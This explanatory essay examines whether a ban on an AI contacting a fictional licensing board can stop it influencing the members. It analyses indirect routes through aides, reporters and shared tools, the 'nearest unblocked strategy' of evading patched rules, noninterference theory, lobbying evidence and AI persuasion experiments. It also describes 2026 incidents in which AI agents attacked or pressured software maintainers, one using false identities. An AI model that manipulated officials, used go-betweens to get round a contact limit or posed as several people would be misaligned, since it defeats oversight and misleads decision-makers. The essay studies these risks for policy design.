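# How an AI barred from contacting officials could still influence them, and which safeguards would hold

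## What does a ban on direct contact cover, and what does it leave open?

A direct-contact limit forbids or restricts messages from an AI system to the people who make public decisions. The idea comes from older law, such as the rules on ex parte contact, which restrict private communication with a decision-maker about a pending case. AI systems give people a new reason to want such limits, because they can write fluently to any number of recipients at almost no cost.

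An *official* here means a person with authority to make or vote on a public decision, such as a legislator, a minister, a regulator or a board member. The *persuader* is the AI system whose influence on officials somebody wants to limit, whether it pursues its own aims or a person's. A *route* is any chain of people, documents or tools through which the persuader's output can affect an official's decision. On the shortest route, the official reads what the persuader wrote. Longer routes often run through a *go-between*, a person or institution that passes on the output or its effects, sometimes unknowingly. Examples include an aide who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a memo and a newspaper that prints a campaign's claims without knowing that an AI wrote them.

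### A board of nine

A fictional nine-member board licenses AI systems for public use in one state. A company that has run its system in a few of the state's hospitals now asks for a licence to run it in all of them. Approval requires five votes. Because the system argues well and the company has a lot at stake, the board adopts a direct-contact limit that bars the system from messaging or talking with any member until the vote.

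Whoever drafts even a rule that short must decide which contacts it covers. A member may open the system on her own phone and ask whether the licence is a good idea, in which case she started the exchange. The company may want to demonstrate the system at a public hearing with all nine members in the room. Another firm may sell the members a document summariser that runs on the same model under a different name. A strict ban would cover all three cases, while a loose one would cover only unsolicited messages. Whatever the wording, the board cannot fine a program, so in practice the company has to configure the system to refuse, keep logs of what it sends, and answer for any breach.

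A ban on direct contact is blunt, but it avoids the need to regulate persuasion itself. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, considers an outright prohibition and points out that nearly anything might persuade somebody. For example, the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving foreigners' opinion of Thailand. The paper argues that a ban wide enough to catch every kind of influence would take in a large share of AI, while a narrower one would leave many loopholes. A direct-contact ban accepts the loopholes to avoid covering too much, and bars only a message from this system to one of these nine people.

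The rule is simple enough that an engineer at the company and a member of the board would describe it in the same way. An inspector can check it with nine names, two dates and a log. Nobody has to judge what a message contains, which saves a lot of work. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists what goes into that judgement: severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, duration and reversibility. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these factors, but rarely about whether an email went to a board member on a given date.

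An inspector can check the rule where they can see the sender's side, but a recipient often has no reliable way to tell who or what wrote a message. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces objections to a California bill on AI and public participation from two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition. The groups doubted that a public body could work out whether AI was involved without prying into the people who write to it. The rule is therefore much easier to check for a known system under a supervised operator than for a system that nobody has identified.

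### What stays open

Even if the company obeys the ban perfectly, the system can still influence members indirectly. Staff speak to their member every day and may also speak to the system. Briefing authors, who write the memos, summaries and evidence reviews that members read before a vote, can take facts or wording from it. Constituents can send letters that the system drafted, or repeat arguments they picked up from it. The press can carry claims that began with the system to members who would never have opened a message from it. A shared information tool, such as a chatbot, search engine or summariser, can give the same slanted answer to aides, briefing authors and reporters at once.

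In January 2023, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *AI and Political Lobbying*, published on Schneier on Security, imagined a system that could model political networks as well as write. Such a system could influence a legislator through direct communication, public relations, or the interest groups that legislator listens to. The essay warned that the use of AI might be especially hard to detect when it guides human actors. This was conjecture, with no observed case, but the detection problem doesn't require an advanced system. If the company's lobbyist asks the system what to say and then says it in a member's office, the log of messages to the board won't show the system's involvement.

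*Channel substitution* is the shift of influence from a closed route to one that is still open. It occurs only if closing the direct route makes a person or a system try harder to use another route, or makes what arrives by that other route count for more. The existence of an open route doesn't show that this has happened. The aides in the example would probably have consulted chatbots anyway, and any influence that came that way was there before the board adopted its rule. Without substitution, the rule removes one part of the persuader's influence and leaves the rest unchanged. With enough substitution, the rule reduces that influence very little and may make what remains harder to see.

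### Three cases that need different remedies

A member could receive a slanted memo because an AI system had an aim of its own, because a person used an AI system to get a result, or because a tool introduced a slant that nobody intended. These cases look the same to the member but call for quite different responses.

Training could leave the hospital system with a tendency to favour its own wider use, without anyone at the company wanting this or knowing of it. The board need not settle whether today's systems have aims in any deep sense, since a stable tendency would be enough to cause the trouble. Lobbying law is of little use here, because a fine does not deter a program and the company has no lobbying plan that it could disclose. The remedies are mostly technical and mostly lie with the developer, which can test for the tendency before release, monitor what the system writes about the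 licence to anyone, and retrain it or switch it off if the tendency shows. A limit on direct contact can be added to these measures, but on its own it protects only nine officials' inboxes and leaves the system free to talk to everybody else in the state.

When a company or a person uses the AI, there is somebody to hold responsible, and the law has familiar tools such as registration, disclosure and penalties. A contact limit has a different weakness here, because it restricts the AI but not its owner's other means of influence. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million. A rule addressed to Claude or ChatGPT would not restrict any of that spending. In the fictional case, the company's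 lobbyists could call all nine members on the day the limit took effect.

Not every use of AI to reach officials is suspect. The essay in Schneier on Security named accessibility as the biggest possible benefit, because few people can afford an experienced lobbyist but almost anyone could use software. It still predicted that people who are already powerful would gain most, since lobbying also takes insiders and money. It would therefore be better to penalize concealment and false identity than all use of AI, because a blanket penalty would hurt a patient group with no lobbyist the most and barely inconvenience a company that has one.

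The easiest case to forget is an AI that tilts officials' views without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately does not require that anyone intend the change. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, which Google had not intended. The board could be influenced in a similar way if six of the nine aides used a popular summariser that tends to put benefits ahead of risks. There would be nobody to fine and no hidden aim to detect. A contact limit would hardly affect this case, because the aides consult the tool themselves and nobody sends the members anything. It would help to test the tool on documents whose contents somebody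 already knows, and to check that members also have sources that do not depend on it. The definition in *Artificial Influence* also covers only users, while the official who matters most here may be one who has never opened the tool and only reads the memo.

### True arguments and manipulation

An AI system can change an official's mind by giving her a good reason, meaning true and relevant claims that she can check and weigh. It can also get the same decision by manipulating her, which means bypassing her judgement through methods such as falsehoods, hidden pressure or an appeal to some private fear.

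A message can be entirely true and still manipulate. In its discussion of truthful AI, *Artificial Influence* borrows a distinction between a narrow standard, under which a system avoids stating falsehoods, and a broad one, under which it also avoids using true statements to mislead. The hospital system would be making an argument if it told all nine members that it missed four diagnoses in the pilot, explained why, and attached the data. It would be manipulating them if it left out the four failures and sent each member a different true story about a patient it helped, picked to match an illness in her own family, even though every sentence would pass the narrow standard.

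European law draws roughly the same line. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act, use a concept of "lawful persuasion". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawful persuasion operates within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy. Influence is prohibited only if it goes beyond those bounds.

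Commentators disagree about whether the ban on manipulative techniques requires intent, which matters a good deal for the summariser with the unintended tilt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or deployer intend to cause significant harm. The test seems to favour the Forum's reading, because its wording on distortion and harm doesn't make intent a condition. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the practice must have the "objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour, and Arthur Cox describes the harm as one that the distorted behaviour causes or is reasonably likely to cause.

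A contact limit depends only on who sends a message and who receives it, so it blocks the honest report of four missed diagnoses as well as the nine tailored stories. Nobody has to judge content, but if the system has found an error in the safety data that no human has noticed, the limit keeps it from telling the nine people who most need to know. A defender of the limit can reply that the finding may still go into the decision record, the file of evidence and argument on which the vote must be based and which others can inspect and answer. I think this reply is fairly good, because a sound argument loses little when opponents can read it, whereas nine appeals to nine members' private fears would look very odd side by side in a public file. The reply does assume that members read the record.

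The ban blocks direct contact whatever the content, but both true and manipulative arguments can still reach a member through her aide. Labeling them as AI-generated would not filter out the manipulative ones, since *Artificial Influence* notes that AI may still persuade people who know it is not human.

### The law in late 2026

As of late 2026, no known law bars AI systems as such from addressing officials. But the evidence is mostly American, and a council or parliamentary committee somewhere may well have such a rule in its standing orders.

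The law closest to a ban on direct contact is California's SB 1159, signed on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part under seven access and participation laws, but does not forbid them to write to anyone. An older California statute, summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, forbids certain bots to deceive people about being artificial, but only in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. It would not cover deception meant to influence a licensing vote by nine board members. The European ban depends on technique and harm, so a system that sent every official in Brussels a transparent and accurate letter would not breach it.

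The fictional board would therefore have to write its own limit, most likely as a condition of considering the application, and the company would be accountable for compliance.

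## Does closing one route move influence to another?

Suppose the board adopts its limit and the company makes the system obey it perfectly. Whether the lost influence then moves to another route depends on whether a person or an AI is still trying to get five votes. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this question in which the AI itself is trying to get the result.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

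*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, deals with systems that choose actions by their consequences. Such a system takes the best option available. If its programmers penalise that option, the system takes the best one that escapes the penalty. The new choice will often be very similar to the old one, because whatever made the old one attractive tends to make similar options attractive too.

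In the article's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on a list, and it considers inventing one that isn't listed. When they forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin of their own accord. The machine and the paid humans are go-betweens, which the AI uses because the rule limits only what it does itself.

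The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be searching for ways to get a result, so that it keeps searching when one option is blocked. Second, there must be too many options for a rule-writer to list. This is why the article contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where you can ban the centre square and be certain that no other square has the same effect. Third, the rule-writer must lack an exact test for a bad outcome, because with one they could simply forbid bad outcomes.

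The board's case clearly meets the last two conditions. Nobody could list every path from the system to the nine members, and nobody has an exact definition of improper influence. The condition about searching is more doubtful. A summariser that happens to put benefits ahead of risks isn't trying to win votes, so the ban won't change its slant. A company that wants a licence certainly does search, even if its AI doesn't. The article gives the example of people who keep to the letter of a new law by using a near copy of what it forbade.

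A commenter on the article, Paul, objected that reasonable developers would never build a system to maximise one thing subject to an improvised list of exceptions, because such a design looks doomed. He may be right about developers, but that offers the board little reassurance, because its contact limit is an improvised exception added to a system whose training it doesn't control.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares adding such exceptions one at a time with teaching a system what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot in a hurry knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch against breaking white vases, but the robot then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on. It would be better if the robot could infer from the first few patches that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong wonders whether a more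 capable system could even work out from patches about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children. He also worries that it might learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

Readers of the post disagreed about how hard this would be. One pointed out that a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase doesn't then smash the rest of the shop. Another argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. The reply was that this tendency helps only when the rule people want is also the simplest. Armstrong himself later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say which part he disagreed with.

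The simplest rule a system could learn from a contact limit is probably the wrong one. "Never message these nine people" fits everything the board has written down and is much simpler than "don't try to sway these nine people in private". To teach the system the wider rule, a developer would have to train it on cases where it reaches a member through an aide or a reporter, and mark those as violations too.

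Programs were finding gaps of this kind decades ago. A reader of Armstrong's post cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each player to keep a minimum share of the fleet's tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led Lenat to consider using warships as the tenders, which satisfied the rule and was so useful that it prompted a rule change.

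### Access rules and noninterference

In computer security, an access rule such as "A may not write to B" can hold while A still affects B. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a stronger property called noninterference, which holds when nothing one group of users does has any effect on what another group can see.

To state the property exactly, write down everything that everybody does, in order, and call this sequence *w*. Now delete every action by A and call the shorter sequence *purge(w)*. A is noninterfering with B if

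what B sees after *w* = what B sees after *purge(w)*

for every possible sequence *w*. The definition doesn't mention messages from A to B at all, and so it makes no difference how many people or machines stand between them.

Suppose an aide asks the hospital system how the pilot went and uses its answer in a memo that a board member later reads. The log contains no message from the system to any board member, so the company has kept to the contact limit. But the member would have read a different memo if the system had not answered. A contact limit therefore secures only the access rule, not noninterference.

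Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, complained that it is easy to think up perverse systems that satisfy the letter of an access policy but are obviously insecure. His remedy was to first state the policy as a limit on what can affect what, then ask which mechanism would enforce it. The board has instead started with a mechanism, blocking messages, and hopes that it amounts to a policy about influence.

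Noninterference is harder to apply to a board than to a computer program. Goguen and Meseguer said that their approach also works for entirely manual systems, but they counted only the information that users get from the system, and board members learn a lot elsewhere. An engineer can also test a program by running it twice, with and without A's actions, but nobody can rerun a week at the licensing board. The board can therefore use noninterference to define complete separation, but an inspector couldn't check for it with a log.

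The board shouldn't want complete separation either, because that would keep members from learning of a real error in the safety data that only the system had found. Rushby worked on a more useful kind of policy, called channel control, which lets A affect B only through named intermediaries. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Information may pass from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries the address headers. Goguen and Meseguer tried to express such policies in 1982 but got it wrong. According to Rushby, the first satisfactory version came from Haigh and Young, who saw that you have to examine the whole sequence of actions after A's and check that a permitted intermediary acts before B is affected.

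The equivalent rule for the board would be that the system's output may affect members only through the decision record. An aide who pastes the system's paragraph into a private memo would then be creating an unapproved channel. Rushby added in a footnote that saying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. That is true here too, because a record that accepts anything would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone.

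### Two models of the nine-member board

Neither the search argument nor noninterference shows how much influence gets through after a ban. Two small models help with that, although their numbers are invented.

Suppose the company has ten days to work on winning the vote. A day of direct contact yields 10 points of influence, and a day of briefings yields 7. The company spends all ten days on direct contact and gets 100 points. If the board then bans direct contact, the company moves all ten days to briefings and gets 70 points, so the ban removes 30% of the influence. If the company had stopped trying instead, the ban would have removed all of it, so the remaining 70 points are due to substitution.

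This model assumes that effort moves freely between routes, that the total amount of effort stays fixed, that the tenth day on a route is worth as much as the first, and that the company knows which route pays best. None of these is quite realistic, and the result is sensitive to them:

- If the company has to spend two of its ten days finding out who writes the briefings and what they need, it has eight days left and ends up with 56 points.
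- If it can work longer, it gets back to 100 points after a little over 14 days on briefings. The ban then costs it time and costs the board the protection it hoped for.
- If each extra day on a route is worth less than the one before, the company will have used both routes from the start. Let influence grow with the square root of effort, for example. The company would then have spent about two thirds of its time on direct contact and one third on briefings. After the ban the influence that comes through briefings rises by about three quarters, but total influence falls by 43%.

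The last case is perhaps the most realistic. Substitution is clearly happening, since the briefings carry much more influence than before, but the ban does more good than in the simple version.

The other model leaves out effort. The company needs one more vote and could try five routes to get it: direct contact, staff, constituents, the press and a shared information tool. Each succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. All five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. If the board closes direct contact, four routes remain and the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

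The ban achieves little in this model, even though nobody reacts to it, because four other routes were already in use. If channel substitution also occurred, a small improvement in those routes would cancel the ban's effect. Raising each route's chance of success from 20% to a little over 24% would return the company's overall chance of success to 67%.

In the model, each closure lowers the chance by more than the one before. The first lowers it by 8 percentage points, to 59%. Closing a second route lowers it to 49%, a third to 36%, and a fourth to 20%, a drop of 16 points. This suggests that a board that closes one route and sees almost no effect shouldn't conclude that such rules are pointless.

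The assumptions of equal strength and independence both matter a lot. If direct contact had a 50% chance of success and each of the other four routes had 20%, banning it would lower the chance that at least one route succeeds from 80% to 59%. If instead all five routes carried the same argument to the same member, and she would accept or reject it however it reached her, the routes would succeed or fail together. The chance of success would then stay at 20% after the ban.

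### What campaign donors and lobbyists did

American campaign finance law has been a rough example of the first model for decades. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap donations to candidates but struck down limits on independent political spending. Issacharoff and Karlan argued in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999) that political money, like water, has to go somewhere. If interest groups spend money because they care about outcomes and think spending helps, they will still care about those outcomes when one form of spending is capped.

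Many groups were reluctant to take the open route, however, because buying their own advertisements annoyed the candidate they supported, who lost control of the campaign, and openly offended the one they opposed. They preferred to give money to both sides. Issacharoff and Karlan thought that this reluctance gave way once limits became tight enough, and cited research showing that independent spending in Wisconsin rose dramatically after contribution limits took effect there in 1994. When Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading advocate of reform, voluntarily restricted his campaign in 1998 and began to fall in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a media campaign for him.

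They worried even more about where the money went than about how much of it remained. Candidates have to take positions on many issues and parties have to hold coalitions together, which limits what any one donor can get, but an outside group can spend everything on a single issue. A state commission in Wisconsin similarly rejected tight restrictions on contributions just before an election, partly because they might push money towards less accountable organisations. The board could face the same problem, because a message to a member leaves an entry in a log, while a conversation with her aide may leave no record.

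The article argues from examples, and in one of them money did not shift to independent spending. Minnesota had strong spending limits and publicly funded debates, and its 1998 governor's race drew no independent expenditures. Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler standing for the Reform Party, won. Issacharoff and Karlan expected well-funded groups to learn from this and spend independently next time, and they may have been right.

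Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, tried to measure whether capping companies' campaign donations leads them to seek influence in other ways. A company's political action committee, the fund through which it donates to campaigns, could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle. They reasoned that a company gives to a candidate until another dollar of donations is worth only a dollar to it. If the cap stops it sooner, another dollar may still be worth more than that, which gives the company a reason to look for another way to spend. Using data on large American companies, they estimated that companies held back by the cap spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per cycle. Chief executives also gave more of their own money to a candidate when their company's committee had reached its limit.

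This is better evidence than a list of anecdotes, but it isn't a study of a ban. The cap stayed the same throughout the years studied, so Fremeth and colleagues could compare companies at the cap with companies below it, but not the same companies before and after a limit was introduced. Companies that reach the cap may simply care more about politics. The researchers used statistical controls and looked closely at donations around the cap to rule this out, but we should be a bit suspicious of their estimate because it is at least fifty times the $10,000 that a company could give any one candidate. Even for a company that reaches the cap with many candidates, this looks like a lot of money to replace a few blocked donations.

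In 2007 Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which added reporting duties for registered lobbyists and made former members and staff wait before they could lobby. The number of registered lobbyists then fell. The Washington Examiner's opinionated piece *Liberal good government reforms fail again* (2013) said that more than 3,400 lobbyists had stopped reporting and that they had merely stopped calling themselves lobbyists.

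Washington lobbyists, lawyers and recruiters interviewed for Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) most often attributed the fall to the 2007 Act and President Obama's executive order on ethics. In Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013), the political scientist Timothy LaPira blamed the Act's tougher penalties and reporting rules. The president of the lobbyists' association named a tough economy as one cause of the drop in reported lobbying revenue, but was also worried about colleagues working unregistered. The fall began around 2008, when the financial crisis gave many clients a reason to cut back, so the timing can't separate these explanations.

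Some evidence suggests that unregistered people were doing lobbyists' work. The University of Warwick's *Shadow lobbyists run rampant in the swamp* (2020) reports that the economists Mirko Draca, Rocco D'Este and Christian Fons-Rosen identified 109 former members of Congress and senior staff who worked at lobbying firms between 1998 and 2012 and might have been lobbying without registering. A firm's revenue rose by 10% to 20% when one of them joined. That increase is hard to explain if they spent less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client, the level at which the law requires registration. The CAGE Research Centre (2023), where Draca was director, reported that such "shadow lobbyists" had become more common, particularly since 2008, and said the Act's waiting period might be a reason.

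But 109 people over about fourteen years can't account for the 3,400 who disappeared from the register, and some of the 3,400 surely did stop lobbying. Unregistered lobbying is also older than the Act. According to ProMarket, a publication on business and politics, Tom Daschle, the former Senate majority leader, became a "special policy adviser" at a large law firm in 2005 and registered as a lobbyist only in 2016. LaPira and his colleague Herschel Thomas sampled names from a commercial directory of lobbyists and estimated that about half of federal lobbying goes unregistered. Their estimate doesn't show how much of that unregistered lobbying the 2007 Act caused.

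Even those who carried on may not have changed route. A former lobbyist with a new job title can sit in the same office and make the same case to the same people. Similarly, if a summariser ran on the hospital system's model under another name, the same model would still be influencing the board.

### Why crime often doesn't move

Criminologists have long worried that a burglar who finds one street well guarded will walk to the next one. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder in a particular place. The evaluations yielded 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to another area, time or target. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures, which criminologists call diffusion of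 benefits. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of totals across nearby areas, when crime moved to those areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the measure itself.

Influence blocked on one route may not move to another. Burglary often depends on opportunity, and someone who loses one opportunity may not look for another. Offenders also may not know where new security measures end, so they become careful over a wider area. A contact limit could have a similar side effect. An aide who knows the board has barred the system from messaging her boss may hesitate to paste its answer into a memo.

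The review's findings are probably less reassuring for the licensing board, for two reasons. First, unlike an opportunistic offender, the company wants one particular decision from nine particular people and can't take its application elsewhere. Second, the evaluators could count displacement only where they looked. A burglary on the next street produces a police report, but a suggestion to a briefing author may leave nothing to count. The review shows that displacement is far from automatic, but its 26% figure is not an estimate for lobbying or for AI.

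### What slows substitution, and what cheap AI labour changes

Friction of some kind held back both the donors who feared offending candidates and the burglars who didn't bother to walk further. Substitution is partial when the open route takes more effort, takes longer, or carries less of the original effect. All three apply to the board. The company must find out which aide handles the licence and give her material she can use before the vote. By the time its argument reaches a member, the aide may have shortened it, weakened it, or set it next to an opponent's reply, and any loss along the way makes the open route weaker than the closed one.

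Cheap AI labour clearly reduces the first of these frictions. A company that once paid someone for a week to read the board's old reports and draft six versions of a submission can now have an AI system do much of this in an afternoon. In the first model, the company's effort is then no longer fixed at ten days. It can supply the 14 days it needs on briefings at almost no extra cost, so the 30% reduction disappears.

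But if labour were free, the company would already have been using every route as heavily as it could before the ban, and would have no spare effort to move. Influence would then be limited by the recipients' time and trust. An aide has only so many hours to read, and she will read the fortieth submission less carefully than the first. If every applicant has the same tools, she will probably start to ignore all their submissions, or rely on people she already knows. Cheap labour can't replace the trust that an experienced lobbyist has built with her over ten years. It may even make that trust more valuable, which would favour companies that already have it.

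Cheap labour also does not remove the reputational risk for anyone who acts under their own name. Campaign donors hesitated to spend independently because they would have to face the candidate afterwards. The company has a similar reason not to be caught working around the limit, because it will have to face the board again when its licence comes up for renewal. A system that acts under an invented name, or for an operator whom nobody can trace, faces much less of this risk. The ability to hide who is speaking may therefore contribute more to substitution than low cost does.

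The effect of timing is harder to judge. AI can speed up preparing an argument for a new audience, but it can't make a newspaper publish sooner or a public hearing take place earlier. If a limit on direct contact begins a week before the vote, little time remains for these slower routes, but much of the direct contact may have already happened. Starting the limit a year before the vote prevents more direct contact but leaves more time for the slower routes.

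Influence can also move to another route without anyone planning it or making an effort. A board member who can no longer ask the system about the licence may ask her aide, who then asks the system. She now gets the answer from someone she trusts, with no sign that it came from the system. This is also the only way a contact limit could increase the influence of a tool with an unintended slant, because the member relies more on people who use the tool. A ban on members using the system therefore needs to come with another way for them to get their questions answered.

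### Two incidents with AI agents in 2026

Most of the evidence so far is about people, but two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In each case the target was a maintainer, someone who looks after open-source software and decides which changes to accept.

In the first incident, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then published an attack on him. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, since the agent turned to public pressure after the ordinary way of getting code accepted had failed. But the maintainer's refusal wasn't a ban on contact, so the incident also shows that an agent can turn to the public even when no one has cut off its access to the decision-maker.

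One such episode can't show that blocking an agent makes this behaviour more likely. We would also need to know how often agents attack people who accept or ignore their work. Such attacks are presumably rare, but a single case can't establish the rate. It also matters how far the agent's operator had encouraged such conduct, since that decides whether the remedy lies mainly with the operator or the developer.

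In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that an agent had used false identities to put pressure on a maintainer. This is the more worrying of the two incidents for a contact limit, because the board's log is useful only if the inspector knows which messages came from the system. An agent that writes as several people is still using the direct route rather than moving to another, but its messages look to the recipient as if they came from several people who agree.

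Neither target was a public official. A maintainer often works in public without staff and may have to deal with an attack alone. A board member usually has aides who screen her mail, a lawyer to call, and a duty to give reasons for her vote. These might protect her from such crude pressure, but they also give an agent more people to approach. An aide who receives three polite letters from three invented patients has less reason to be alarmed than a maintainer who finds an attack on himself online.

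## How persuasive is AI, and how much survives when people pass its message on?

To influence officials it is barred from contacting, an AI has to persuade a go-between, who then has to persuade the official. Researchers have measured the first step fairly well, at least for ordinary people chatting with an AI, but the second has to be inferred from studies of legislators and from economic theory.

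### Conversations with paid volunteers

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

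The average AI version the researchers tested moved people by 9.4 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. In one of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Instructing it to offer facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Across the different styles of argument, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. These results suggest that the board in our example should worry at least as much about a long run of plausible facts as about separate appeals to the private lives of its nine members.

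Many of those facts were wrong. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make information up made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims seems to persuade more people and also get more of its claims wrong.

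### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments didn't show whether a skilled human could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

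The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

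| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI's average.

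Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour rather than opinions. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, donations rose by 21 pence after a conversation with the AI and by 7 pence after one with a canvasser. The effect therefore extends to behaviour, but giving away 21 pence is very different from casting a public vote on a hospital licence.

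The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

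The fading of persuasion matters less when the system reaches a member through an aide than it would if the system persuaded her directly. If the aide writes a memo the same afternoon she talks to the system, the memo records the aide's view when the effect is strongest, and the member will read that view whenever she opens the file. If the member instead asks for the aide's opinion nine months later, little of the effect may be left.

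The two projects share a lead researcher and several others, so their agreement isn't independent replication. The link between claims and persuasion is very strong in the 2026 data, but it comes from averages over 13 groups, and averages usually show stronger links than data on individuals. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence, but it changed message length and the delay between messages together, so it can't separate their effects. Outsiders would also find it hard to recheck the claim counts, because the UK AI Security Institute's policy allowed only 24 of the transcripts to be released.

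### What a memo leaves out

An aide who has talked to the system for 15 minutes writes her boss a half-page summary rather than handing over the transcript. The experiments give some idea of how much of the AI's persuasive effect is lost in that step.

AI is less persuasive when it has to be brief and when it can't reply. Holding the AI to the debaters' length and pace cut its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. In the 2025 experiments, participants who read a single 200-word message from an AI moved about a third less than those who had a conversation with the same model. The AI can't answer a member's objections to a memo, and an aide who is asked about them may not remember what the system told her.

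These losses overlap, since a 200-word message is also shorter than a conversation, so multiplying them would be wrong. A loss of about a third seems a fair guess for a memo that faithfully condenses the AI's argument. A less faithful memo would presumably lose more.

As an illustration, suppose that an AI shifts an aide's view by 10 points and that each retelling halves the shift. The aide then moves the briefing author by 5 points, and the briefing author moves the member by 2.5. If each retelling keeps a share *r* of the shift, the amount left after *n* retellings is

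10 × *r*ⁿ

Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would shift the member's view by 5 points instead of 2.5, but so would removing one go-between. If everyone in the chain trusted the person before them, so that each retelling kept 80% of the shift, the member's view would move by 6.4 points with no improvement in the AI. The number of go-betweens and how much they are trusted therefore matter as much as the AI's skill.

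Assuming again that the effect halves when an aide passes the message on, an AI that moves an aide by 13 points would move the member by 6.5. Elite debaters moved the people they talked to by 8.3 points. A good human lobbyist with access to the member could therefore influence her more than an AI that is more persuasive but has to go through her staff.

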